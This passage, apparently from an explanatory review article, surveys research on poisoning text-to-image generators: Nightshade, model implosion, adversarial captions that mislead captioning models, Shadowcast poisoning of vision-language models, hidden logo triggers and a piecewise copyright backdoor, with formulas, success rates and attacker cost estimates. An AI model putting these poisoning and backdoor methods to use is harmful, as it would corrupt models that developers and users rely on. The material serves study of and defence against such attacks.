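$F$ is the image encoder of a generator that the attacker can run, and $D$ measures the distance between two encoded images. The perturbed dog image should therefore be as close as possible to the cat image in the encoded form that the generator learns from. The budget $p$ limits how much the picture may change. Nightshade measures this change with LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to a person, so it can change pixels more where people are less likely to notice. The result is a clean-label sample.

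Consistent poisoned samples can outweigh a larger number of varied clean ones because their effects on the model's weights add up instead of cancelling. Suppose every sample pushes the weights by the same amount $g$. If $m$ poisoned samples all push in the same direction, their total push is $mg$. If $n$ clean samples push in random directions, they mostly cancel, and their total push is only about $\sqrt{n}\,g$. In that extreme case, 100 consistent samples would have as much influence as 10,000 scattered ones. Real dog pictures are less scattered, since they all show dogs, but they still differ in breed, pose, background and caption. A model that already draws dogs well also learns little from another dog picture, so the clean samples barely counteract the poison until it has begun to move the weights.

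### What about 100 samples did

Shan and colleagues found that Nightshade needed about 100 samples to make each of the four models draw the wrong thing for a concept, roughly a fifth or less of what the dirty-label attack needed. It worked 70% to 80% of the time with 50 samples and more than 84% of the time with 200.

These rates understate the damage, because they count a picture as a failed attack whenever CLIP still recognises the attacked concept. Some of those pictures were useless too, such as a dog with six legs. People who judged the pictures that still showed the right thing found only 40% usable after 25 poisoned samples and 20% after 50. Someone who wants to make a model worse at drawing dogs therefore needs fewer samples than someone who wants it to draw cats instead.

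An artist doesn't know which model will train on a picture, so the researchers computed perturbations on one model and used them to poison another. Success ranged from 72% to 90%, compared with up to 96% when both models were the same. That is encouraging for artists, but some of these models are similar. Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 share an image encoder, and SDXL's has the same design with newly trained weights. A model with a different kind of encoder would be a harder test.

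The effect also lasted when the researchers kept training the poisoned model on only clean pictures. After 200,000 of them, Nightshade still worked 84% of the time. Concept sparsity probably helps here as well, because at a rate of 0.04%, only about 80 of those pictures would be for the attacked word.

All these attacks used update sets of 100,000 pairs or a small model trained on a million, so it is unclear whether 100 samples would be enough for a commercial model trained on billions. The researchers also put the poisoned samples directly into the training data. In practice, a filter might remove some of them, although the standard filters they tried did little against Nightshade.

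### Spread to related words

A model poisoned with Nightshade to draw cats for "dog" also draws the wrong thing for "puppy", "husky" and "wolf". The attacker needs no extra samples for this. The text encoder gives related words similar vectors, and the generator processes them all with the same weights, so changing its response to "dog" also changes its response to the others. The effect extends beyond synonyms. After an attack on "fantasy art", SDXL also drew dragons and castles from *The Lord of the Rings* badly.

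Shan and colleagues measured this on SDXL by sorting 2,000 concepts by how far their text vectors were from the attacked concept's. The percentages in the table are success rates measured with CLIP.

| Distance from the attacked concept | Concepts at that distance, on average | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
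| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The researchers treated words less than 4.8 apart as related, a cut-off based on the distances between synonyms. The 5% to 6% in the bottom row is no higher than the rate CLIP's errors produce on an unpoisoned model, so an attack on one word does not affect most of the vocabulary. More poisoned samples strengthen the effect on nearby words much more than on the attacked word, where success is already close to its maximum.

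A developer therefore can't undo an attack on "dog" just by blocking or rewording prompts that contain the word. The spread also makes the attack easier to notice, since users would see the fault in dozens of prompts instead of one.

### When the whole model breaks down

Artists who use Nightshade pick different words to attack, so Shan and colleagues also poisoned many concepts in SDXL at once. They judged the results by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated pictures with real photographs using features that an image classifier extracts from them; lower scores are better. The clean model scored 15.0. The score rose to 28.5 with 100 poisoned concepts, 39.6 with 250, and 47.4 with 500. Pictures of random noise scored 49.4. At 250 concepts, SDXL did worse than AttnGAN, a generator from 2017, which scored 35.5.

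This damage affected ordinary prompts, including ones about concepts that nobody had poisoned. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 samples each took 25,000 poisoned samples. The paper gives the size of the clean update set as 100,000 pairs in one place and 50,000 in another, so there was one poisoned sample for every four clean ones, or for every two. That is about as large a share as the traditional attacks used, although attacking a single word takes very few poisoned samples.

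*Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024), from the Chicago group behind Nightshade, examined models that had broken down in this way. The researchers plotted cross-attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that a given word influenced. After they poisoned "bird" with chandeliers, using 200 samples out of 20,000, the map for "bird" showed the outline of a chandelier. When they poisoned "fish" with bicycles instead, the map for "bird" still showed a bird.

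When the researchers poisoned hundreds of concepts, the maps for "seashell" and "balloon", which they hadn't poisoned, gradually turned into scattered noise and the pictures became incoherent. In prompts with two objects, such as a dog wearing a hat, the maps for the two words became nearly identical, so the model could no longer match each word to its part of the picture. The researchers call this breakdown "model implosion".

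### A theory of the collapse

Ding and colleagues explain it by treating cross-attention training as matching two maps. One map has a point for every image and the other has a point for every piece of text, with similar items close together. They call these maps graphs, and call matching them "graph alignment". Each training pair links a point on one map to a point on the other. From these links, the model has to infer where all other text belongs on the image map, including text that wasn't in its training data.

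Clean pairs make this fairly easy, because "dog" and "puppy" are neighbours on one map and their pictures are neighbours on the other. False pairs create links that contradict this pattern. The researchers measure how hard the matching becomes with a quantity called alignment difficulty, or AD. For a training set $\mathcal{T}$ of $N$ pairs, with images $x_i$ and captions $y_i$, it is

$$AD(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i} D_{\text{img:txt}}(x_i,y_i) \;+\; \frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\bigl|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k)-D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\bigr|$$

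The first sum, feature AD, averages the distance between each image and its own caption, so it is high when captions don't fit their images. The second, structure AD, compares two image-caption pairs at a time and measures how much the distance between their images differs from the distance between their captions. Two similar images with very different captions raise it. The weight $\alpha$ controls how much each sum counts, and the researchers set it to 0.8 based on earlier work on matching graphs. They calculate all the distances with CLIP and scale them to between 0 and 1.

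Poisoning one concept barely changes AD. If poisoned samples make up a share $\rho$ of the data, the first part of AD rises by at most $\alpha\rho$, which is 0.008 when $\rho$ is 1%, and the second part changes much less. The poisoned data is therefore about as easy to learn as clean data, so the model learns the false link and keeps the rest of what it has learned. Poisoning many concepts raises AD, which the researchers prove for a simplified case in which different concepts are completely separate.

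The last step, from a high AD to a broken model, is a conjecture. They argue that the links eventually contradict each other so much that no practical model can learn them all, so the model produces a weighted average of the images linked to each word. Averaging a dog, a hat and a chandelier doesn't give a recognizable picture, which would explain the noise.

### How well the theory fits the data

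To test this, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs, with 40 poisoned samples for each attacked concept. They counted a generated picture as accurate if its CLIP match score was above 0.236, a threshold they chose so that the unpoisoned model would pass 90% of the time. The table shows accuracy for concepts they had not poisoned.

| Poisoned concepts | Poison as share of data | AD, dirty-label | Accuracy, dirty-label | AD, clean-label | Accuracy, clean-label |
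|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 90% | 0.441 | 90% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 66% | 0.446 | 72% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 44% | 0.453 | 63% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 34% | 0.465 | 55% |

For each kind of poison, accuracy falls as AD rises, as the theory predicts. However, the amount of poison rises with the number of concepts, and AD hardly distinguishes between the two. In the dirty-label runs, AD rises almost linearly, by 0.036 to 0.038 for every ten percentage points of poison. The proof has a similar limitation because it sets the distance between image and caption to 0 for a true pair and 1 for a false one, which makes feature AD the share of false pairs. The results are therefore also consistent with the total amount of poison causing the collapse, regardless of the number of concepts.

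Structure AD, the part that uses the arrangement of the two maps, fell slightly instead of rising as the researchers poisoned more concepts. They suggest that attacks in random directions partly cancel out. Total AD still rose because the other part has most of the weight. For clean-label poison, that rise depends on $\alpha$. By the published figures, the data with 500 poisoned concepts would count as easier to learn than the clean data if $\alpha$ were below about 0.27.

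AD also isn't a reliable way to compare the two kinds of poison. Clean-label poison in 500 concepts has a slightly lower AD than dirty-label poison in 100 (0.465 against 0.470), but it did more damage, with 55% accuracy against 66%. This is probably because the researchers calculate AD with CLIP, while Nightshade's perturbations target the generator's own image encoder. CLIP still encodes a perturbed image of a dog much like an ordinary one, so AD doesn't reflect much of what the generator learns from it.

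AD also can't explain why some models break sooner than others, because it depends only on the data. With 100 poisoned concepts, 58% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures were both accurate and attractive, again by CLIP-based scores. The figure was 50% for SDXL and only 18% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, because many of the latter's pictures were blocks of a single colour. Ding and colleagues suspect that the image encoders or decoders of the two newer models work poorly with unusual latents. They also acknowledge that the theory can't predict the AD at which a model will collapse.

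The best evidence that variety matters comes from their experiment with CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. They poisoned eight of the classes, making about 32% of all pairs false, and the model still drew the other two correctly 87% of the time. In the main experiment, a smaller share of poison had cut accuracy on unpoisoned concepts to 44%. This fits the theory, because ten classes give the model few contradictions to learn. But the comparison is rough, because the CIFAR10 model was trained from scratch with thousands of pictures per class, and a different classifier scored its output. Poisoning two classes also harmed the clean ones more (62% accuracy) than poisoning eight did, which neither explanation predicts.

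The researchers fine-tuned a model on 5,000 pictures from 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When they had poisoned all 100, accuracy on the other classes fell from 74% to 19%. By then every pair in the fine-tuning data was false, so this again can't separate the effect of poisoning more classes from the effect of using more poisoned data.

The spread to related words could also produce much of the collapse, even if there were no limit on what the model can learn. By the distance table, about 18 of 2,000 concepts lie within a distance of 6 from any given one. If an attacker poisons 250 concepts at random, only about one concept in ten would have no poisoned neighbour that close. Most would have several, each pulling towards a different substitute. Ding and colleagues used the 4.8 cut-off to choose "seashell" and "balloon" as unrelated to any poisoned concept. But Nightshade still had a strong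 effect at distances between 3 and 6 and some effect up to 9, so their choice doesn't rule out spread. They suggest that many concepts become entangled with each other, which is a similar explanation. Testing whether the number of concepts matters in itself would require spreading a fixed number of poisoned samples over more and more concepts.

### Results from other groups and newer models

Researchers outside Chicago have also made poisoning work. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues found that poisoning could make a model produce unsafe pictures for harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat". Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested Nightshade more directly in *The Alignment Illusion*, as a comparison for their own attack. They ran Nightshade on SDXL and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer model that uses flow matching.

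The test measured how often a chosen feature appeared in pictures generated from prompts that didn't ask for it. A picture counted as containing the feature if at least two of three vision-language models detected it.

| Word in the prompt | Feature to add | SDXL, clean | SDXL, Nightshade | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, Nightshade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic accident | blood | 3% | 44% | 5% | 84% |
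| attractive lady | black skin | 2% | 45% | 2% | 92% |
| CEO | baldness | 5% | 75% | 9% | 67% |
| fruit | strawberry | 9% | 91% | 6% | 94% |
| cat | anime style | 4% | 50% | 0% | 52% |
| old | eyeglasses | 27% | 89% | 8% | 63% |

Nightshade had a large effect in every case, and the newer model was no safer, since its rates were higher than SDXL's for four of the six goals. So the attack isn't limited to models that learn by predicting noise. But most of these goals are easier than turning dogs into cats, because the model only has to favour one kind of correct picture over the others. For example, a strawberry is a fruit, and a bald CEO is still a CEO. The experiment doesn't test whether about 100 samples can make a model replace one object with another.

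Another experiment by Duan and colleagues gives some idea of how quickly fine-tuning picks up poison. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 on data that was 2% poison, using images that openly showed the added feature. After the first 128 poisoned samples, all six features appeared more often than with the clean model. They tested the model on the same prompts they had trained it on, which makes success easier.

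Duan and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that poison lasts as long in newer models as it did in Shan and colleagues' experiment. Many developers now finish with preference training, which rewards the model for pictures that people like. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 image generators and found that every one with a public technical report since August 2025 uses it. They poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that it drew Donald Trump for prompts about a joker, then gave it clean preference training, and the effect gradually weakened. This was a single example, and all the prompts in the preference training were about jokers. A developer who doesn't know which word an attacker has poisoned couldn't target the training this way.

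## Fooling the model that writes the captions

Dirty-label poison works only if the false caption is still attached to the image when training starts. A captioning model defeats this attack by replacing the caption. But the developer then relies on millions of new captions that nobody has time to check, so an attacker who can mislead the captioning model can still get a false caption into the training data.

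### Which generators learn from machine-written captions

Wu and colleagues looked up how developers had captioned the training images for 13 generators released between October 2022 and October 2024. The two oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, used captions from the web. In 2023 OpenAI reported that machine-written captions had made DALL-E 3 significantly better. Starting with DALL-E 3, all eight models with documented captioning used a captioner. OpenAI and Google used their own captioners, while the developers of the other six used ones that anyone can download.

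*Visual Generation in the New Era* describes machine captioning as the industry standard, and technical reports from 2025 and 2026 support this. *Seedream 2.0* (2025), on ByteDance's image generator, describes long and short captions in Chinese and English, plus special captions about artistic style or visible text. For *Z-Image* (2025), Alibaba built its own captioner, had people correct captions that failed a check, and retrained the captioner on the corrections. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a captioner helped by two other programs, one that reads text in the image and one that recognises characters, landmarks, brands and artworks. Tencent kept an image only if its caption agreed with what these programs found. That check covers named things, so it might not catch an ordinary statue captioned as a cat.

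Cost pushes smaller projects towards captioners that anyone can download. *GPIC* (2026), an open dataset of 100 million images, ruled out closed models as far too expensive and used Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. Captioning all the images took about 1,500 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. *i1* (2026), an open recipe for training image generators, uses a larger model from the same family. *MONET* (2026), another open dataset, has captions from three open models and one closed model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. An attacker can download an open captioner, compute perturbations against it and check the resulting captions before publishing the images.

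Some developers still use web captions alongside machine-written ones. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) divides the training data into images with their web captions, images with machine-written captions, and images with a blend of both. Alibaba's Qwen team kept the web captions partly because they contain names of plants and cartoon characters that the captioner may not recognise. The team used two models that score how well an image matches its caption to remove mismatched pairs, but only from the part with web captions. A picture of a statue with the accurate alt text "statue" would pass a check like that, whatever the captioner wrote about it.

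*MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator trained on about 3 billion images from public collections, including DataComp and a cleaned version of LAION. The developers captioned the images with Google's open Gemma 4. When an image also had a caption from the web, training normally used the web caption 20% of the time. The developers deliberately applied no filters of their own except to remove duplicates and AI-generated images, though the makers of some of the collections had filtered them earlier. If one of those collections contained dirty-label poison, such as a picture of a cat captioned as a dog, the false caption would therefore still appear about one time in five. The rest of the time, the picture would have a correct caption about a cat, which does little to undo the false link between "dog" and cats.

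Captioners increasingly receive information besides the image. Z-Image's captioner also gets what its developers call meta information, which helps it name public figures and famous places correctly. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes "knowledge captions" that add background information to the description of what is visible. Neither report specifies where this information comes from. If some of it comes from the web page that hosted the image, a publisher might be able to influence the caption without changing the image, but neither report tests this.

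The largest American laboratories now disclose less about captions than they did in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has nothing about them. Google DeepMind's model cards for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Gemini 3 Pro Image refer readers to the cards of the general-purpose models they are based on. Google's model card for Gemini Omni Flash, a video generator, mentions text captions at different levels of detail but not who or what wrote them. Both companies very probably still use captioners, since they adopted them early and found that they helped. But outsiders can't tell which captioner wrote the captions, or whether anything checks them against the images.

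### A statue captioned as a cat

Wu and colleagues call their attack adversarial mislabelling. Suppose an attacker wants a generator to draw statues when users ask for cats, so "cat" is the attacked concept and "statue" the substitute. The attacker takes a photograph of a statue, $x_r$, and a photograph of a cat, $x_t$, and looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \text{Dist}\bigl(\phi(x_r+\delta),\,\phi(x_t)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta| < \epsilon$$

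Here $\phi$ is the captioner's image encoder, which turns a picture into features that a language model uses to write the caption. A program starts with the clean photograph of the statue and changes its pixels a little at a time to move the photograph's features closer to those of the cat. The budget $\epsilon$ limits how far any pixel value may change. Wu and colleagues usually set it to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

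The captioner's language model receives features extracted from the image, not the pixels. These features closely resemble a cat's, so the model writes a fluent, detailed caption about a cat. The developer's pipeline then pairs this caption with the photograph of the statue. The result is equivalent to dirty-label poison, except that the attacker supplied only a picture and the developer's software added the false caption.

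The formula looks like Nightshade's, but here the perturbation misleads the captioner instead of the generator, and the picture shows the substitute concept instead of the attacked one. Any generator's image encoder should still represent the picture more or less as a statue. The same pictures can therefore poison several generators if their developers use a captioner that the perturbation misleads.

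Wu and colleagues could have computed the perturbation in other ways, such as matching the picture's features to text instead of another picture. They chose picture-to-picture matching because it misled captioners more strongly. It also produced detailed captions, which get past filters that remove vague ones.

### How often the captioners were wrong

The tests covered three open captioners that people had used to prepare training data for image generators: LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. The pictures came from LAION-Aesthetics and from Photo-Concept-Bucket, which has many high-resolution photographs. For each collection, the tests used 25 pairs of concepts drawn from the 100 most common. A picture counted as mislabelled only if its caption mentioned the attacked concept, didn't mention the substitute, and, according to CLIP, matched a photograph of the attacked concept better than one of the substitute.

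By this strict standard, the captioners mislabelled 71% to 73% of the perturbed pictures from LAION-Aesthetics and 89% to 93% of those from Photo-Concept-Bucket. The collection made much more difference than the captioner. Wu and colleagues suggest that the rates for LAION were lower because many of its pictures show a single object on an almost empty background, which leaves less detail to hide a perturbation in.

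When the attack worked, the captions usually matched the cat photograph much better than the statue photograph. For 90% of the perturbed pictures, the caption's CLIP score was more than 15 points higher with the cat photograph, and for about 75% it was more than 20 points higher. By comparison, the caption for an unaltered statue scored about 27 points higher with the statue photograph. The false captions were about as long as normal ones, so a developer couldn't find them by length.

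The wording of the prompt given to the captioner hardly mattered. Wu and colleagues tried five prompts on CogVLM, from one asking for as few words as possible to one asking for the most detailed caption. With every prompt, the false captions fitted the cat photograph at least 94% as well as the captioner's description of that photograph did. This helps an attacker, who won't know what prompt a developer uses. The size of the perturbation mattered more. Reducing the budget from 16 to 2 lowered this relative fit from 96% to about 60%, while a budget of 32 misled the captioner only slightly more often than 16 did.

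### From false captions to a poisoned generator

Wu and colleagues then trained generators on the mislabelled pictures. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 image-caption pairs, with 125 poisoned samples for each of 25 concepts. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on dirty-label poison made from the same pictures without perturbations. They counted an attack as successful on a generated picture if CLIP, choosing among 100 concepts, classified the picture as anything other than the attacked concept. By this measure, about 9% of pictures from a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 also counted as successes.

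| Pictures | Captioner | Perturbed pictures mislabelled | Attack success, adversarial mislabelling | Attack success, dirty-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | LLaVA | 73% | 92% | 88% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | BLIP-3 | 71% | 92% | 83% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | CogVLM | 72% | 88% | 87% |
| Photo-Concept-Bucket | LLaVA | 89% | 90% | 86% |
| Photo-Concept-Bucket | BLIP-3 | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Photo-Concept-Bucket | CogVLM | 91% | 95% | 85% |

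With the Photo-Concept-Bucket pictures and CogVLM's captions, the attack also worked 94% of the time on SDXL and 99% on FLUX, a newer generator built on a transformer. These figures aren't comparable with Nightshade's, because Wu and colleagues count a picture of nothing recognisable as a success, while Shan and colleagues required the picture to show the substitute concept. Since a quarter of the fine-tuning data was poison, some of these successes may come from general damage to the model. However, Wu and colleagues report that the generated pictures often showed what the attacker wanted, such as sunflowers for "cow".

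The experiment also used only poisoned samples that the captioner had already mislabelled, leaving out the pictures it would caption correctly. To get 125 false captions, an attacker would need about 137 pictures in the dataset if the captioner mislabelled 91% of them, or about 174 if it mislabelled 72%. An attacker who knows which open captioner a developer uses could avoid most of these failures by running it on the pictures first and publishing only the ones it mislabels.

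Far fewer samples already had a large effect on Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Mislabelled samples per concept | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 9% | 58% | 82% | 87% | 89% | 95% |

The paper reports a result of over 60% for 25 samples in its text, but 58% in its table. By either figure, the first 25 samples had a larger effect than the next 100 combined.

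Wu and colleagues describe adversarially mislabelled pictures as more potent than ordinary dirty-label poison, and on Stable Diffusion 2.1 they were, by 1 to 10 percentage points. They suspect that the perturbation makes the picture harder to predict, so that each training step changes the weights more, and they show that the mislabelled pairs had a higher loss on that model than the dirty-label ones. But the advantage nearly vanished on SDXL (94% against 93%) and reversed on FLUX (99% against 100%), so it is safer to say that a false caption does about the same harm whether an attacker or a captioner wrote it.

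They also trained one model from scratch, using Stable Diffusion 1.5's design and about 500,000 pairs from LAION-Aesthetics, with captions by LLaVA. With 500 poisoned samples per concept, the attack succeeded 97% of the time. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the training lasted only 5,000 steps of 512 pictures, or roughly five passes through the data, which is very short for training from scratch. A model like that might draw many things badly even without poison, and the paper gives no failure rate for a clean model trained the same way.

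### Captioning services from Microsoft and Google

An attacker can't compute $\phi$ for a company's private captioner, and perturbations made for one captioner mislead another less than 1% of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore computed perturbations against eight openly released image encoders at once, reasoning that a change that misleads all eight will probably mislead others.

The researchers first tested these pictures on the open captioners as if they knew nothing about the models. BLIP-3 mislabelled 81% of the pictures and LLaVA 73%, but CogVLM only 19%. Wu and colleagues think CogVLM did better because its image encoder is newer and differs more from the eight encoders. The LLaVA figure probably overstates how well the attack works on an unknown model, because LLaVA's encoder belongs to OpenAI's CLIP family, as do four of the eight.

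Microsoft's Azure AI service mislabelled 42% of the pictures, and Google's Vertex AI 45%. Wu and colleagues kept the mislabelled pictures and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them with the services' own captions. The attack succeeded 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. The researchers tested only the four pairs of concepts on which their original attack had worked best, so the attack would probably succeed less often on a randomly chosen pair.

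Testing pictures on these services is cheap. Microsoft charged $0.60 for 1,000 captions and Google $1.50, and Wu and colleagues needed about five requests per picture. At those rates, finding 125 pictures that work for one concept would cost about $1 with Microsoft and $2 with Google, not counting the computing needed to make them. The attacker would still have to guess which service a developer uses. No technical report for the image generators and datasets described above names Azure's or Vertex's captioning service, although *MONET* uses a Gemini model.

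Wu and colleagues told researchers at Google and Microsoft about the weakness and sent them sample images. Microsoft first acknowledged the message, then replied that the work had no security impact. The paper reports no assessment from Google. Microsoft's answer makes some sense if "security impact" means letting an attacker break into its systems, which a wrong caption doesn't do. But it doesn't address the risk to customers who train generators on the captions.

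The code for the attacks on open captioners is public. Wu and colleagues, from the group behind Glaze and Nightshade, also plan a tool for artists called Hemlock. They hope it will deter companies from training on pictures without consent.

### Whether newer captioners are still vulnerable

LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM date from 2023 and 2024. The pipelines of 2025 and 2026 mostly use newer models, such as Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 or a developer's own captioner. ShareGPT4V, one of *MONET*'s four captioners, is the closest to a model that Wu and colleagues tested, as it has much the same design as LLaVA. None of the technical reports above describes testing its captioner on deliberately perturbed images.

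In the more recent *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) made captioners write chosen captions, including offensive ones, 94% to 96% of the time by changing only 7 of the 577 small patches into which the captioner divides an image. The attack is universal, meaning the same change works on any picture, whereas Wu and colleagues had to compute a new perturbation for each one. But the fixed number of patches suggests that the captioner works on small images of a single size. Qwen3-VL accepts images at many resolutions, so Parekh's success rate may not carry over to it.

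The results for CogVLM are probably a better guide. Its newer encoder resisted pictures made without access to it, but when Wu and colleagues computed perturbations against CogVLM itself, it mislabelled 91% of the altered pictures. So a new encoder can make old poisoned images useless without being any harder to mislead directly. Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 are free to download, so an attacker could repeat the direct attack on them. It is unlikely to fail completely, since it worked on all three captioners that Wu and colleagues tried. But nobody can infer its success rate from the older models, and developers can also process images before captioning them or check the captions afterwards.

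Captioners also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *VIVECaption* (Ananth, Liu and Cai, 2026), a report from Adobe, lists invented details, wrong relationships between objects and errors in fine detail, and warns that the mismatched pairs make generators worse. A developer who finds a statue captioned as a cat may reasonably take it for one of these errors. Ordinary errors are less dangerous than an attack because they don't all link the same word to the same wrong thing.

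An attacker might also poison the captioner, since it too learns from images and text. *Shadowcast* (2024) describes how to do this to vision-language models with samples that look correct to people. To write the text for a picture, the researchers had an ordinary captioner describe it, then had a language model rewrite the description to emphasize the concept they wanted to plant. A poisoned captioner could mislabel unaltered photographs, so the attacker wouldn't have to add anything to the generator's training data. *Shadowcast* measures the effect on the vision-language model's answers, not on an image generator trained with its captions.

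## Adding logos, hidden triggers and biases that leave normal output intact

An attacker who wants to advertise a brand or spread a stereotype needs the model to keep drawing good pictures that fit the prompt, because a user who asks for a dog and gets a cat knows that something is wrong. A prompt leaves many details open, such as what is printed on a backpack or whether a president is bald, and the attacker can try to decide those details.

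Some of these attacks use samples whose captions are true but omit the detail the attacker cares about, so an alignment filter is unlikely to catch them. These samples are neither dirty-label poison, which has false captions, nor clean-label poison, which uses perturbations computed against an encoder.

### Logos without a trigger

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy in different places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. The model then added the toy to every picture they generated, even for prompts like "a cozy campfire scene". This is probably because the training loss requires the model to predict everything in the training pictures, and no word in the captions accounts for the toy, so the model learns to include it in any picture.

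In one attack, a company hides its logo in a collection of attractive pictures and uploads the collection to a sharing site such as Hugging Face, where other people download it to fine-tune their own generators. The company changes only the pictures and has no access to the training.

The difficulty is adding a logo to an existing picture without anyone noticing. Jang and colleagues first taught SDXL to draw the logo. They then had the model slightly redraw each picture several times, with a prompt asking for the logo. The layout stayed the same while the logo gradually appeared somewhere that suited it, such as on a chair. A detector then located the logo, and the program repainted only that spot in the original picture, matching its style. On one tarot card, for example, Nvidia's logo turned into a crown.

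The researchers tested this on 3,000 pictures from a collection of Midjourney output and on a set of 78 tarot cards that people use to teach a model their style. They favoured detailed pictures and left out those where the logo stood out, such as snowfields. After fine-tuning SDXL, they generated 100 pictures from new prompts that didn't mention a logo and used software to check each one for the logo. The table shows averages over eight invented logos.

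| Training pictures with the logo | Generated pictures with the logo, Midjourney set | Generated pictures with the logo, tarot set |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

People who checked the images the software counted as successes agreed with it 85% of the time. The true success rates could be a little lower, or higher if the software also missed some logos.

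These shares of poisoned images are very large. Even when every training picture contained the logo, fewer than half of the generated pictures did. Poisoning a quarter of the 800 million images used to train Lens would mean planting 200 million pictures, which no advertiser could do. The attack is therefore a much greater risk for people who fine-tune on small shared collections than for companies that crawl the web.

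With a trigger, the attack needs far less poison. In one test, Jang and colleagues added "4K, high quality" to the captions of poisoned pictures only, since many users type such phrases. In another, they put the logo only in pictures of backpacks. With 5% poison, prompts with the phrase produced the logo 45.5% of the time and prompts with "backpack" 48.5%, slightly more than 100% poison achieved without a trigger. With 1%, the rates were 6.5% and 8.5%. This is concept sparsity again, because the only clean pictures that counteract the poisoned ones are those that share the trigger.

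To test whether people would notice the logos, the researchers showed reviewers a mix of 25 poisoned and 25 original pictures, one at a time, and warned them that an attacker might have altered some. Reviewers rejected few of the poisoned pictures, but easily spotted logos that the researchers had simply pasted on. The paper gives the exact rates only in a chart. GPT-4o flagged poisoned pictures slightly more often than people did, but it wrongly flagged originals about as often. Judging pictures one at a time favours the attacker, because the logo is most noticeable when it repeats across pictures. GPT-4o did better when it saw several pictures together.

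Recaptioning may be a bigger obstacle to the attack. Jang and colleagues kept the original captions, which didn't mention the logo. If a developer recaptioned the images with phrases like "a backpack with a red bird logo", the model could link the logo to those words and draw it mainly when someone asked for it.

A logo can also spread from one model to another. When the researchers fine-tuned a clean model on the output of a poisoned one, the clean model began to draw the logo too. If half of the first model's pictures contain the logo, the effect is similar to poisoning half of the second model's training data. According to the table, the second model would then draw the logo in about a quarter of its pictures, so the logo should become rarer with each generation of models.

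Jang and colleagues also explain why they didn't build on Nightshade. When they used one fixed cat picture as the target, the model drew that same picture whatever else the prompt asked for. When they used varied cat pictures, the effect faded. They give examples of this rather than success rates. Shan and colleagues' figures wouldn't have revealed the first problem, because an image would still count as a cat even if the model drew the same one every time.

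### A copyrighted picture in pieces

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, consider a copyright owner who wants a model to reproduce a picture so that the owner can sue the model's developer. The developer has kept the picture out of the training data, so the paper's attack, SilentBadDiffusion, plants the parts of the picture there instead.

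A vision-language model lists the protected picture's main elements and describes each in a short phrase, such as "red eyes" or "smiling face". Another program cuts out each element. A language model then writes a caption that includes the phrase but describes a different picture, and an image generator paints that picture around the cut-out. If the result looks too much like the original, the generator makes a new one. Each sample has a fitting caption and contains only one element of the protected picture. After a model has been trained on these samples, the attacker enters a prompt that lists all the phrases, and the model puts the elements back together.

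The researchers counted a generated picture as a copy if SSCD, a model for detecting copied images, scored its similarity to the original above 0.5. This threshold is fairly strict, since a generated picture from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI scored only 0.47 against the photograph it was said to copy. The closest poisoned samples scored about 0.44 on average, so they wouldn't count as copies either.

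They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in two settings, each with 20 target pictures. In one, the clean data was 842 pictures of Pokémon and the targets were other Pokémon. In the other, the clean data was 3,000 pictures from LAION and the targets came from Midjourney. With 5% poison, the trigger prompt produced copies of the target 9% of the time for Pokémon and 17% for Midjourney pictures. With 15%, the rates were 37% and 55%.

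More clean data weakened the attack. With an average of 118 poisoned samples, the copy rate was 25.2% among 5,000 clean pictures, 15.7% among 10,000, 4.6% among 30,000 and 1.1% among 60,000. Even 1.1% might be enough for an owner who needs evidence for a lawsuit, because they can generate a hundred pictures and keep the best one, but an advertiser would gain little from a logo that appeared that rarely. The attack also fails with too few poisoned samples, as six among 10,000 clean pictures produced no copies.

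The attacker doesn't need control over training but must supply both images and captions. Wang, Shen and colleagues suggest buying expired domains from a public dataset's list, though they acknowledge in their appendix that captions are harder to change than images. If a captioner rewrote the captions, the link between phrases and image elements could still survive, because the phrases describe things that are in the images. But the captioner would have to use the same words for an element each time, and the attacker would have to find out what those words were.

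### Whether stronger models are more vulnerable

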